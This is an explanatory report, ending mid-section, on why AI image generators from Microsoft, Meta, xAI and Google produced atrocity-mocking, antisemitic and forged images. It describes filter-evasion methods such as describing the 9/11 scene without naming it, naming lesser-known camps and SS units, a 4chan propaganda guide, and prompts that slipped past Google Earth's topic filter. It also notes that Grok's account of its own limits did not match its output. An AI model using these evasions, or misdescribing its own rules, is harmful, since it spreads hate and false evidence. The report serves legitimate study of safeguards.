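# Offensive and atrocity-related pictures from major AI image generators, and why safety filters miss them

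## What does the safety filter on an image generator do?

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits a picture from a user's request, called a prompt, which can be text, a reference picture or both. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all offer image generators to the public, and each company has rules about what its product may draw. A safety filter is any check that stops requests or finished pictures that break those rules. Filters can fail by letting through pictures that the rules forbid or by refusing requests that the rules allow, which is called over-blocking. Since 2023, all five companies' generators have produced pictures that mock atrocities, spread hatred or show gore, sometimes for users who had not asked for such content.

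People make 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and outside software that connects to OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put the figure at more than 3 billion. No staff could look at that many pictures, so software does nearly all of the checking. If one picture in every million broke the rules and got past the filters, OpenAI's models alone would still produce 4,000 such pictures a week.

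### From prompt to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, the developer takes a large collection of captioned pictures, adds random noise to them in stages until nothing recognisable is left, and trains the model to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. The software turns the prompt into numbers, which guide each step towards a picture that fits the words. Some generators are built into a chat model, including the one OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which can transform a user's photograph as well as create a new picture.

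Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training picture closely, but they can also combine things that never appeared together in training. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Princeton University by training small diffusion models from scratch on simple computer-drawn images, so the exact contents of the training data were known. One experiment used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 pairings. The models were trained on only some of the pairings, with every shape and every colour included at least once, and then asked to produce the others. With 11 pairings in training, they got the shape right 93.2% of the time and the colour right 94.5% of the time. With three quarters of the pairings in training, they got everything right. At a fixed number of images, adding new pairings helped, but adding more copies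 of the old ones did not.

The ability has limits. The models kept failing to combine shape with number of objects, however many pairings the training data covered. They also did badly beyond the range of sizes they had learned. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw one with a radius of 24 pixels but failed from 27. So the models mostly recombine familiar parts, at least in the case of toy models drawing circles and arrows. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to natural images.

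*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its experiments with coloured handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities' faces suggest that diffusion models hold something like reusable prototypes of concepts, which a method can find and merge into combinations absent from training. The method assumes that the model already has the separate concepts, and the paper notes that large commercial-scale models may well have very many of them.

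A developer can remove bad pictures from the training data, as OpenAI did to some extent for its 2023 generator, DALL·E 3, taking out the most graphic sexual and violent material and images of some hate symbols. But offensive pictures can also combine harmless subjects, such as a cartoon mascot and a burning building from a news photograph. A model that can draw both can probably draw them together, even if nobody has drawn that picture before. Developers therefore still rely heavily on checks that run when a request comes in.

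### The model and the product around it

The model is the trained network that turns a prompt into a picture. The product is what a company builds around it: the app or chat window, the account rules, and most of the safety filters. People often say that "the AI" refused or drew something when a separate piece of software may have made the decision.

One model can sit inside several products. OpenAI offers its image models in ChatGPT and also through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* reported in September 2026 that Adobe had already put one of them into Firefly, its own image tool. The same prompt can get different treatment depending on the door it comes in by. This was already so in 2023. Before releasing DALL·E 3, OpenAI had people do red-teaming, which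 means testing a system by trying to make it break its rules. Those testers used both ChatGPT and the API, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) warned that the two had partly different safeguards and could give different results. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, safeguards and test results.)

Filters can stop most of the rule-breaking pictures that an image model draws. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts specifically to get forbidden pictures out of its new generator. In the ordinary mode, the model drew a rule-breaking picture for 685 of them (22.0%). The filters would have caught 658 of those pictures, so 27 would have reached someone using the product. The proportion of rule-breaking pictures that filters catch is called their recall, which was 96.1% in this test.

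OpenAI tested itself, using its own prompts, rules and automated grader. As it points out, the prompts were also far nastier than everyday traffic, so the 27 failures can't be scaled up to estimate how many there would be among 4 billion images. Even with these limitations, the gap between the model and the product is large enough to be meaningful.

People in AI policy disagree about where safeguards belong, given gaps like this one. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticised the widespread assumption that safety belongs to the model, which they thought was behind companies' heavy spending on red-teaming before release. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted many of their points but rejected the blanket claim,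 arguing that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it.

How much a safety filter has to block depends partly on how the image model was trained. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts through two modes of Images 2.0, one of which reasons before it draws. It had trained the reasoning mode to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, so only 6.7% of that mode's results broke the rules before filtering. OpenAI had to run the prompts more than once to collect enough bad pictures to study. After filtering, the two modes had almost the same share of safe results (99.1% and 99.2%), though the reasoning mode relied less on its filters.

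### Three places to stop a request

A request can fail at the prompt, at the model or at the finished picture.

A safety filter first checks the prompt. It can compare the words with a blocklist, a list of words that trigger a refusal, or pass the prompt to a classifier, a model that sorts text or pictures into allowed and disallowed. DALL·E 3 had both. ChatGPT also often rewrote users' prompts before the generator received them, partly to add detail and partly to bring them within the rules, for example by removing the names of public figures. Checking prompts has since become harder because users can add reference pictures, and a harmless holiday photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can together produce a cruel edit of a real person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a check on the picture and the instruction in combination.

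The model's own refusal comes next. In a product like ChatGPT, the user talks to a chat model, which may decline to pass the request on to the image generator. People are most used to seeing this kind of refusal, which comes as a polite paragraph. The model may also comply halfway and draw something milder, as the reasoning mode of Images 2.0 does. This hardly looks like a filter to the user, who still gets a picture.

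The output check, the last of the safety checks, examines the finished picture before the user sees it. If the picture fails, the product discards it. A developer described such a rejection in *API Issue*, a complaint posted on OpenAI's forum. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". According to the complaint, ChatGPT always accepted what the API had rejected. This is one annoyed customer's account, though it fits what OpenAI had written years earlier about DALL·E 3.

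Companies use more than one of these checks because each has an obvious weakness. A check on the prompt covers only what the user wrote or uploaded, and innocent words can describe a forbidden picture. OpenAI's testers found this with early versions of DALL·E 3, and OpenAI concluded that prompt checks were not enough by themselves. A check on the finished picture avoids that problem, but the picture alone may not show why somebody wanted it. The same drawing of a Nazi rally could be for a history lesson or a recruiting poster.

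### Harm, reputational risk and brand safety

Filters enforce rules, which companies write for different reasons. One reason is to prevent harm to the people in a picture, the groups it attacks, or the viewers it deceives. A fake nude of a schoolteacher, for example, harms the teacher even if nobody finds out which company's software made it.

Reputational risk is the chance that a picture embarrasses the company whose product made it. Suppose a reporter gets a generator to draw a children's cartoon character grinning at the scene of a massacre, and the newspaper prints the picture with the product's name in the headline. The story damages the company's reputation even if no one else has ever requested such a picture.

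Brand safety is an older term from advertising for keeping a company's name away from content that would embarrass it. A typical example is an airline that does not want its advertisement to appear beside a story about a plane crash, even if the story is accurate and important.

The three often support the same rule, such as a ban on racist caricature, but they can differ in borderline cases. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, discusses such cases. It was published in March 2025, the week the company put its new generator into ChatGPT. The company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing real-world harm. When a request seemed offensive, staff tried to ask whether their discomfort came from personal taste or from a danger to somebody. They decided against a complete ban on swastikas because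 the symbol has legitimate uses in teaching and in some cultural settings, and said they would work on better ways to detect misuse. They chose stronger restrictions for users under 18.

The company wrote this post to explain why it loosened its rules, and it expects some readers to see lower safety standards. Still, the question it puts to staff is useful because they cannot answer it from the usual test scores. Recall measures the share of rule-breaking pictures that a filter catches. Blocking a forbidden picture raises the score even if the picture would only have embarrassed the company, and letting through a harmful picture that the rules don't cover does not lower it. OpenAI has made some effort to address this, and in its 2026 cards it reports a shift from matching pictures against a list of categories towards judging the risk of a harmful result.

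### The pictures at issue

Atrocity-related imagery means pictures that depict, mock, falsify or glorify mass killing, terrorism or genocide. Some of it is perfectly respectable, such as a memorial poster or an illustration for a textbook. The trouble comes from a handful of kinds, which overlap with one another and with other offensive material:

- Mockery of atrocities, where a terrorist attack or a death camp becomes the setting for a joke, often with cheerful characters from children's television.
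- Hateful caricature, which exaggerates the supposed features of an ethnic or religious group in order to demean it.
- Gore, meaning graphic injury and death, whether or not the scene refers to anything real.
- Invented historical photographs, which look like records of a real event although no camera took them. The viewer is the first victim of these, and after that anyone who relies on the genuine photographs.
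- Sexualised pictures of real people. These are a large subject of their own, and they matter here because the same filters have to stop them and because they have led companies to change those filters.

Companies categorize forbidden pictures differently. OpenAI's September 2026 card divided its test results into nine categories: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing, and "other". The "other" category includes religious figures, religious satire and compromising depictions of real people. No category is specifically for mockery of the dead or faked history. A bright, bloodless cartoon about a massacre might count as hate or extremism, or might not clearly fit any category.

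## How did Microsoft's image generator come to show cartoon characters carrying out 9/11?

In early October 2023, people used Microsoft's free image generator to make pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants, Kirby, Mickey Mouse and other cartoon characters flying planes towards the Twin Towers. Microsoft had blocked some of the obvious words, but users could get the same scene by describing it in ordinary language. Within days, people on the message board 4chan were using the tool to make antisemitic propaganda.

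Microsoft started changing its filters almost immediately, so the tests described here only show how the generator behaved at the time. They are still useful because reporters recorded which words the filters blocked, which ones they allowed and what images the generator produced.

### A better model in a free tool

Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, part of its Bing search engine, in March 2023. On 3 October it gave all the tool's users free access to a new model, OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, Microsoft promised that the model would follow prompts more precisely than any before it, and described a moderation system that removed harmful or inappropriate pictures. By then, people had made more than a billion images with the tool.

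OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 has the same date. OpenAI's testers had found the weakness that users were about to exploit, which was that innocent words could produce a forbidden picture. OpenAI called these words "visual synonyms" and gave the example of asking for "red liquid" instead of blood.

According to the card, OpenAI had also loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent pictures in the training data and added narrower ones for things like hateful imagery. The broad filters had been removing too many pictures of women, and loosening them also left more data to train on. As a result, more pictures of violence presumably stayed in. That probably matters little for the 9/11 cartoons, since a model can learn to draw planes and skylines from peaceful photographs.

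### The words Microsoft blocked

Microsoft's blocklist was already inconsistent before the 9/11 pictures spread. In late September, 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that the tool refused any prompt containing "Julius Caesar", even one for Caesar petting a cat. "Caesar" alone produced moody pictures of a Roman leader. The tool refused Hitler and Stalin but accepted Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. Microsoft replied that it was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that could be harmful even if they did not look harmful.

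A filter that blocks a full name but accepts half of it is probably just matching text. Such a filter has no information about who Caesar was, so someone has to anticipate each name and variant.

Know Your Meme's *Bing AI Characters Doing 9/11* (2023) traces the trend to a picture of the cartoon cat and mouse Tom and Jerry, posted on Twitter on 30 September. A screenshot shows that the prompt named 9/11 directly, without a workaround. On 3 October another user posted two characters from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* flying towards the towers and thanked Microsoft Bing in the caption. Others replied with their own versions, including one whose prompt used the abbreviation "WTC".

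The news site 404 Media picked up the story on 4 October in *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*. By then, "9/11", "twin towers" and "World Trade Center" all returned errors, according to Know Your Meme's account of the tests. Kotaku, a video game site, reported that "terrorism" was also blocked.

### A cockpit and two skyscrapers

The reporter, Samantha Cole, got around the block by describing what the scene looks like. She asked for a character sitting in the cockpit of a plane, flying towards two tall skyscrapers. The SpongeBob prompt that 404 Media published did not name a city.

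No term in that description is suspicious on its own. Cockpits appear in children's books, and architects often write about pairs of skyscrapers. The blocklist therefore had nothing to match, and DALL·E 3 was unusually good at drawing what users described.

The finished picture still had to pass Bing's output check, but Microsoft did not explain what that check looked for. Writers at The Verge, a technology news site, generated a picture of Nintendo's Mario flying a plane, with the towers visible outside the cockpit. As described, the picture contains no injury, weapon or hate symbol, so a check for violence could easily have scored it as a harmless cartoon of a character flying a plane.

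Kotaku argued that the pictures weren't really related to 9/11 at all, just Kirby in a plane near some generic skyscrapers, and that people "fill in the blanks". Other reporters thought the buildings looked like the World Trade Center, and the model may well have learned to connect tall twin skyscrapers with those particular ones. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with people when an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a real celebrity in response to "a famous pop-star". It hardly matters to the viewer which account is right. Somebody who remembers 2001 will recognise the attack from a plane and two towers, with a grinning children's character at the controls, while a small child would just see SpongeBob in a plane.

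The Tom and Jerry picture is an even better example. According to the screenshot, the user had asked for the pair *stopping* the attackers by storming the cockpit. Know Your Meme describes the result, which got about 66,000 likes in a week, as Tom and Jerry flying planes on 9/11. People could mistake the heroes for hijackers because two characters in a cockpit look much the same either way.

This also makes the rule hard to apply. An undated version of Microsoft's content policy for Image Creator forbids pictures that depict "an act of terrorism". Most people would say that a picture of SpongeBob flying a plane at the Twin Towers breaks this rule, but the plane hasn't hit anything, and the picture shows terrorism mainly because viewers expect it to hit the towers.

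### What happened when Microsoft blocked the towers

The best account of Microsoft's response is The Verge's *Bing's AI image generator tries to block 'twin towers' prompts* (5 October 2023). Writers at The Verge had made 9/11 pictures with the generator. One of them contacted Microsoft for comment, then tried again and found that "twin towers" now triggered a content warning. A colleague got the same warning for prompts that asked only for the Twin Towers or the World Trade Center.

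After the block, a longer prompt describing two matching towers in New York still produced the pictures, with Mario in the cockpit. The new rule did stop people who just wanted an ordinary picture of the old skyline.

The exact order of events is unclear. On 4 October, 404 Media reported that the towers' names were blocked, a day before The Verge described the block as new. Microsoft may have changed the list more than once, or the rules may have differed between Bing's chat window and the Image Creator page. The company would not tell The Verge whether it had recently blocked anything to do with the towers.

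Microsoft seems to have tightened the filters further soon afterwards. AIPressRoom's *Microsoft Lobotomizes Bing’s Image Generating AI*, an unsigned newsletter item and so weaker evidence than the named reports, describes a retest using Donald Duck. The tool now refused any prompt that mentioned towers alongside the plane. It also refused to show Donald *angrily* flying a plane into New York City, but it accepted a prompt for him walking angrily into a gym. The filter therefore seems to have done more than check for single banned words. It still allowed Donald flying a plane into New York City when the prompt left out the anger. PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023) reported on 12 October that ordinary users were complaining about refusals of harmless requests.

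In November, Bing also briefly refused prompts containing "Disney", after people had used the tool to make fake film posters with the company's logo, according to 404 Media. The reporter described the studio without naming it and got a slightly blurry logo. A few minutes later, Bing accepted the word again. The tool's restrictions changed several times while she was writing the article.

### Bellingcat's tests

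Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mostly from public online material, showed that the gaps in the generator's filters went well beyond the 9/11 cartoons. Its article *The Folly of DALL-E*, published on 6 October, identified two filters from the outside. One seemed to be a blocklist of keywords, and the other checked the generated image and reported unsafe content.

The keyword filter consistently blocked "Nazi", and it also blocked "Hitler", "Auschwitz", "Dachau" and "torture". But prompts often worked if they named less famous concentration camps or particular Nazi military units, including the SS killing squads that murdered Jews in occupied Eastern Europe. The list apparently consisted of widely known words, so it missed many that are familiar to the people most likely to want such pictures.

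Bellingcat then tried the same prompts on three rival image generators, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. In one test, it asked for Winnie-the-Pooh as an SS commander visiting a camp. Neither Bing nor its three rivals refused. Bing generally added more explicit Nazi symbols, such as swastikas and eagles, than the others. Midjourney was particularly good at keeping such symbols out, which suggests that Microsoft could have done better with the technology of the day. It is not clear from the outside how Midjourney did this.

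In another test, Bellingcat asked for an Islamic State execution without naming the group. The prompt described Pooh as a militant in a desert, holding a knife over a kneeling prisoner in an orange jumpsuit, with the group's flag behind them. Bing drew a recognisable version of the scene, although in one image Pooh and the prisoner had swapped places. Islamic State had filmed its killings in this style, and the clothes, setting and pose were enough to recreate it.

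The rival generators mostly failed to draw this scene. One picture had nobody kneeling, and another had a flag that said "Pooh". Bellingcat found that these generators struggled with complicated prompts whether or not the content was offensive, so their pictures were less disturbing because they were worse at following the prompt, not because they were safer. A company that improves its model without changing its filters therefore makes its product more dangerous, and Bellingcat thought this was roughly what had happened at Microsoft.

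Bing also reproduced company logos better than the other generators. When Bellingcat added a bag of Doritos to the execution scene and asked for a prominent logo, the tool replaced the militants' flag with a Doritos flag and changed nothing else. A 4chan user had used this ability to make a poster for an imaginary Pixar film about the Holocaust, with realistic Pixar and Disney logos and a smiling cartoon Hitler in front of starving prisoners.

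### The 4chan campaign

People disagreed about whether the 9/11 cartoons harmed anybody. Vice, whose reporters had made their own pictures of Disney characters as guards at Abu Ghraib prison, found many of the images on the surface hilarious and "not particularly harmful", though embarrassing for the companies. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, told Vice that the main question is who, if anyone, is harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* includes automated assessments that classify the affair as an "incident", with actual harm, based on some news articles, and as only a "hazard" based on others.

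The victims of the pictures made on 4chan were much easier to identify. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, published the day after the SpongeBob story, described a thread inviting people to make "propaganda for fun". A visual guide showed them how to generate a picture, caption it to look like part of a political campaign, and post it on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. Its first picture, apparently made with the same kind of description that had worked for SpongeBob, showed an Orthodox Jewish man flying a jet into the towers. The picture illustrates the antisemitic conspiracy theory that Jews were behind the attacks.

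According to Bellingcat, the guide's author wanted memes to be funny, provocative and easy to understand, with a "redpilling" message, one that draws people towards extreme beliefs. Other pictures showed Orthodox men about to eat a baby or carrying migrants across the US border. People could use any software, but the guide called Microsoft's tool the "quick method" (Fortune, 2023). It was free, ran in a browser and followed instructions well. One poster complained about how "censored" Midjourney had become.

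Bellingcat counted 254 posts on 4chan's politics board, /pol/, that had linked to Image Creator since 1 October. This count includes posts with no picture and leaves out pictures that people shared without the link. Five weeks later, Kaplan's (2023) article for the watchdog group Media Matters, *4chan users are generating images with Nazi imagery and other “propaganda”*, found more than 300 such links since late September. Together, the two counts would put most of the links in the first week, which is odd, so the searches may have worked differently. Kaplan also found that the threads containing those links had drawn at least 100,000 replies, many with what appeared to be AI-generated pictures, which is a better indication of the scale. Nobody has a reliable count of the pictures.

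The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit group, tracked 43 images from the campaign on X (formerly Twitter) and found that they received 2.2 million views between 5 October and 16 November 2023, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal that December. The most widely shared post was a set of scenes from an imaginary Pixar film with smiling Nazis running concentration camps. The researchers reported 66 posts to X as hate speech, and X appeared to have acted on three of them. Microsoft's generator may not have made all 43 images, because people were also using other AI tools.

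The threads continued after the news coverage ended. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) studied about 900 pictures posted from April to July 2024 in the same series of /pol/ threads and on an X account that reposted 4chan material. They identified 66 as AI-generated, of which 28.8% were antisemitic and 9.1% contained Nazi imagery. The sample is small, most of the 900 pictures came from the X account, and the researchers relied on an automated detector to pick out the AI-generated ones. They did not trace the pictures to particular generators, so the study shows that the activity continued but not whether Microsoft's tool was still involved.

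### What the companies said

Microsoft told The Verge, Bellingcat and Vice in nearly identical statements that, as with any new technology, "some are trying to use it in ways that ...", and that it was putting guardrails and filters in place. Its communications director, Caitlin Roulston, also told The Verge that the company would improve its systems to help prevent harmful content. Microsoft told Vice that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time.

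The statement fits the 4chan campaign reasonably well but the cartoons less so, because a user who asks for a famous character in a funny situation is doing more or less what Microsoft advertised. The company did not say which words it had blocked or why its output check had passed the pictures. By December, Roulston was warning that people who kept trying to break the rules could lose access to the service, but Microsoft did not say how many had. The 4chan threads had carried a similar warning that certain words would eventually get users timed out.

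OpenAI told Bellingcat only that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3." This was true, and it left Microsoft to explain the filters. OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT included rewriting prompts so that branded objects would look generic, which might have prevented the Doritos flag. But DALL·E 3 had not yet launched in ChatGPT when Fortune wrote about the campaign on 10 October, so reporters had no easy way to compare the two products.

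### What a longer blocklist could have fixed

Some of these failures happened just because terms were missing from the blocklist. Microsoft could have added "WTC", the remaining concentration camps and the main SS units with a reference book and a few days' work. It could also have blocked "9/11" before the launch. The list included "Auschwitz" but not other major camps, so it looks hastily written.

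Longer lists of blocked words also stop more legitimate requests, though. A teacher making a poster for a memorial visit needs the name of the camp as much as a troll does, and is probably less willing to look for a way around the refusal. A colleague at The Verge who asked only for the World Trade Center had already run into this problem.

Microsoft could not have blocked the cockpit prompt by banning the individual words "plane", "skyscraper" and "two" without making the tool useless for many other pictures. It can ban the words in combination, as it apparently began to do, but then it has to do the same for every other notorious event that people would recognise from a few objects. A rule for the Islamic State scene, for example, would have to cover all the different ways of describing a prisoner and a knife.

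A better check on the finished picture could have caught some of what the list missed. A swastika is visible whatever words the user typed, and so is a man with a knife standing over a kneeling prisoner. Microsoft already checked finished pictures, so its failure to catch these had more to do with how well the check worked than with what was possible. A picture of SpongeBob with a plane and two towers is harder to catch, because the software would have to connect the plane and towers with the September 11 attacks and then judge that a cartoon character doesn't belong in the scene.

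4chan's guide told people to add captions after downloading the picture. A drawing that looks merely odd when generated can become propaganda once somebody adds a caption, and by then Microsoft's filters have already run.

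## Have newer image generators stopped making such pictures?

Newer image generators still make such pictures. In November 2025, two years after the SpongeBob pictures, reporters got Google's newest image generator to draw Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers without disguising the request. Generated pictures have also become much more realistic since 2023, so people now use them for forgeries as well as jokes. Some forgeries show bomb damage that never happened. Others show invented prisoners of Nazi concentration camps, or real prisoners with faces quite unlike their own.

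Most of the evidence about particular products comes from reporters and researchers who briefly tested a new tool and published the pictures it made. These pictures prove that a generator will produce a given kind of image, but they are little help in estimating how often it refuses, because the testers rarely report how many prompts they tried.

### Meta's stickers and Grok's launch

Meta had a similar problem in the same week as Microsoft, in early October 2023. It had just added an AI tool to Messenger that turned a few typed words into a cartoon sticker. Users posted stickers of child soldiers with guns, the Nintendo villain Waluigi holding a rifle, and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, with bare buttocks. Meta replied that its models, like all such systems, could return inaccurate or inappropriate results. It evidently did not want these pictures, so its filters had presumably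 failed.

With Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, there was hardly a filter to fail. In August 2024 xAI let paying users of X make pictures with it, using a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. The Verge asked for Donald Trump in a Nazi uniform and got a recognisable Trump in something close to one. It also got a smiling Barack Obama holding a knife near Joe Biden's throat. The one request that Grok refused outright was for a naked woman. Grok did produce a list of limits when The Verge asked for one, but a chatbot's description of its own rules may be made up, and the pictures didn't match it. (The much larger scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures of real people came in 2026.)

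### Mickey Mouse again

Google's case is more surprising because its Gemini app normally has strict filters. In November 2025 Google added a new image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to the app and offered a free version worldwide. The most detailed early test is The Verge's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, published on 21 November.

The Verge asked the app for a plane hitting the Twin Towers and for a gunman in the bushes at Dealey Plaza, the Dallas square where an assassin shot President Kennedy in 1963. (According to a popular conspiracy theory, there was a second gunman.) The app produced both scenes, as cartoons and as realistic photographs, with "no resistance whatsoever". In one attempt the man in the bushes was holding a camera, so The Verge told the app to replace it with a rifle. A check of that instruction alone would have found only a request to swap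 one object for another.

Other pictures showed the White House on fire, Pikachu at the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the dog from Wallace and Gromit riding in Kennedy's car. The Verge also got a picture of Donald Duck on the London Underground during the bombings of 7 July 2005. The generator added a cartoonish "boom", a fleeing crowd and a newspaper reporting the attacks.

The Verge did not mention 9/11 or Kennedy in its prompts to Nano Banana Pro, yet the generator added the dates of the events along the bottom of the pictures. Kotaku could argue in 2023 that viewers were reading 9/11 into the earlier pictures, but the dates rule out that explanation here. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* had advertised the model's "world knowledge" and its ability to connect to Google Search, so the information needed to recognise the attack was somewhere in the system. Google's filters either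 did not use it or were not set to block such pictures.

Which written rule the pictures broke is less clear. In its guidelines for Gemini, Google aims to make the app as helpful as possible while avoiding "real-world harm or offense". The Verge found no official list of banned content, though it reported that Google prohibits violent material and hate speech, among other things. The picture of Mickey Mouse hitting the towers would offend many people, but it shows no blood and attacks no ethnic or religious group. The realistic picture of the gunman is a better example of harm, because it is false evidence about a real murder.

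From the outside, it seems that no filter applied to these requests, rather than that one failed. Microsoft's hasty blocklist had stopped the phrase "twin towers" within days in 2023, but Google's app accepted the landmark by name two years later. Google may have allowed it on purpose, since blocking the towers also stops people who want the old skyline, as it did on Bing, and the moment of impact is one of the best-known news pictures of the century. Those would be decent reasons to allow a plain illustration of the attack, but poor ones to allow a picture of Donald Duck on the Tube. Google did not immediately respond to The Verge's request for comment.

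How realistic the pictures look matters as much as what they show. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) quoted Jeremy Carrasco, who makes online videos, as saying the model was a step forward specifically in realism. He told NBC News, "You will be fooled by an AI photo," and thought most people probably already had been.

### The button in Google Earth

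Google Earth shows satellite and aerial photographs of most of the planet, and journalists use it to work out where somebody took a picture or video. On 30 July 2026, Google added a button to it for making fake images. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, the product manager, Horowitz (2026), suggested showing pupils Pompeii before the eruption, or a client a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo.

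The tool used a newer model, Nano Banana 2. According to Google's documentation, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the tool captured the user's current map view and used it as the base for the new picture. The user typed a change and could refine the result with further prompts. The fake therefore kept the real streets and coastline around the change.

Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online research, was among the first to try nastier requests. He made pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR, the American public broadcaster. NPR's reporters easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol under flood water (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). An Axios reporter made pictures of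 missile sites in Iran and a cratered American air base for free (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026).

Google tells users in its AI policy not to engage in "misinformation, misrepresentation or misleading activities", according to *Google launches new satellite image AI tool alarming researchers* by AFP, a French news agency. Google also told critics that it prevented image creation on "harmful topics". When AFP tested that claim, the tool produced images of an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia and an Islamic State training ground in Syria.

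There seems to have been some kind of topic filter. *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, reports that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, got past it with slightly vaguer prompts. The team's pictures included a collapsed Eiffel Tower and Russian tanks in Kyiv.

But a better topic filter would still have missed many of these pictures, because their topics, such as power stations and floods, are not harmful. Google's own documentation gives a small solar farm on a hillside as an example, and drawing that is nearly the same task for the software as drawing a nuclear plant in the Iranian desert. One of AFP's fakes showed a warehouse in the state of Georgia with vans inside. That picture could cause trouble only because Donald Trump has falsely accused Georgia of widespread election fraud. To stop it, a filter would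 have to take account of American politics as well as the picture's contents.

A generated picture of a burning oil terminal is more misleading in Google Earth, where it looks like a record, than on an ordinary image generator, where it is an illustration. Van Ess wrote that such a forgery need not look convincing by itself because "it inherits the credibility of the map it was born on."

Some of the fakes were not convincing on their own. In PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone*, the tester asked for tanks on a street near home, and some came out as large as buildings. Ordinary users could also make only a couple of pictures a day. Other results were much better. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a nuclear analyst put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and invited readers to tell them apart.

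### Could viewers have checked?

Google's main defence was that every picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own software can detect. Anyone unsure about a picture could ask Gemini. According to the documentation, pictures would also carry a visible watermark, and users were not allowed to export them from Google Earth. But Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reported in Fortune that Google had used only invisible watermarks. The export restriction did little, since anyone could take a screenshot.

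Checking whether pictures were AI-generated did not work reliably either. BOOM reported that BBC Verify had tricked Gemini into labelling its fakes as real, and that van Ess had run his pictures through a Google verification tool without finding a watermark. BOOM also cited Hive's AI detector, which rated one of the fakes as almost certainly not AI. The Hive result is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as PC Gamer explained, van Ess had given the detector a real screen recording of himself making the picture.

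Even a perfect watermark only helps people who look for it, and someone scrolling past a picture of a burning oil terminal is unlikely to check. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Fortune that in her research on chatbots, ordinary disclaimers often failed to stop people from following harmful advice. Her research is on text and may not apply to pictures, but it gives reason to doubt that a label solves the problem.

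People were already faking satellite pictures, though it took more work. Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, someone took a real Google Earth view of a US naval base in Bahrain and used AI to add damage. The forger left every parked car where it had been in the original. According to BOOM, the picture had 950,000 views before fact-checkers caught it. NPR reported that real satellite pictures later showed damage to the base, but not the damage in the fake.

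The button in Google Earth reduced that work to writing a sentence. Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, expected this to make fakes more common and worried that governments would find it easier to dismiss genuine pictures. Van Ess likewise wrote that an official can dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI, and "he doesn't need the tool for that". The official only needs people to know that the tool exists. Satellite pictures have helped disprove officials' false claims. When Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures about the shooting down of the airliner MH17 in 2014, Bellingcat compared them with Google Earth's dated archive and showed that they were fabricated.

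The Federation of American Scientists' analyst did not expect such pictures alone to start wars or influence military targeting, and worried more about panic and public opinion. Google pointed out that the generated pictures never appeared on the map that other people see, but it still withdrew the feature on 31 July, one day after launch. In a statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It said that screenshots appeared to show policy violations and that it would work on stronger guardrails. When Fortune asked a week later whether the feature would return, Google did not immediately answer.

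### Invented photographs of the Holocaust

The testers in the Google Earth case were mostly trying to expose a problem, but the people who make false Holocaust photographs mostly want money, and they have published a great many of them.

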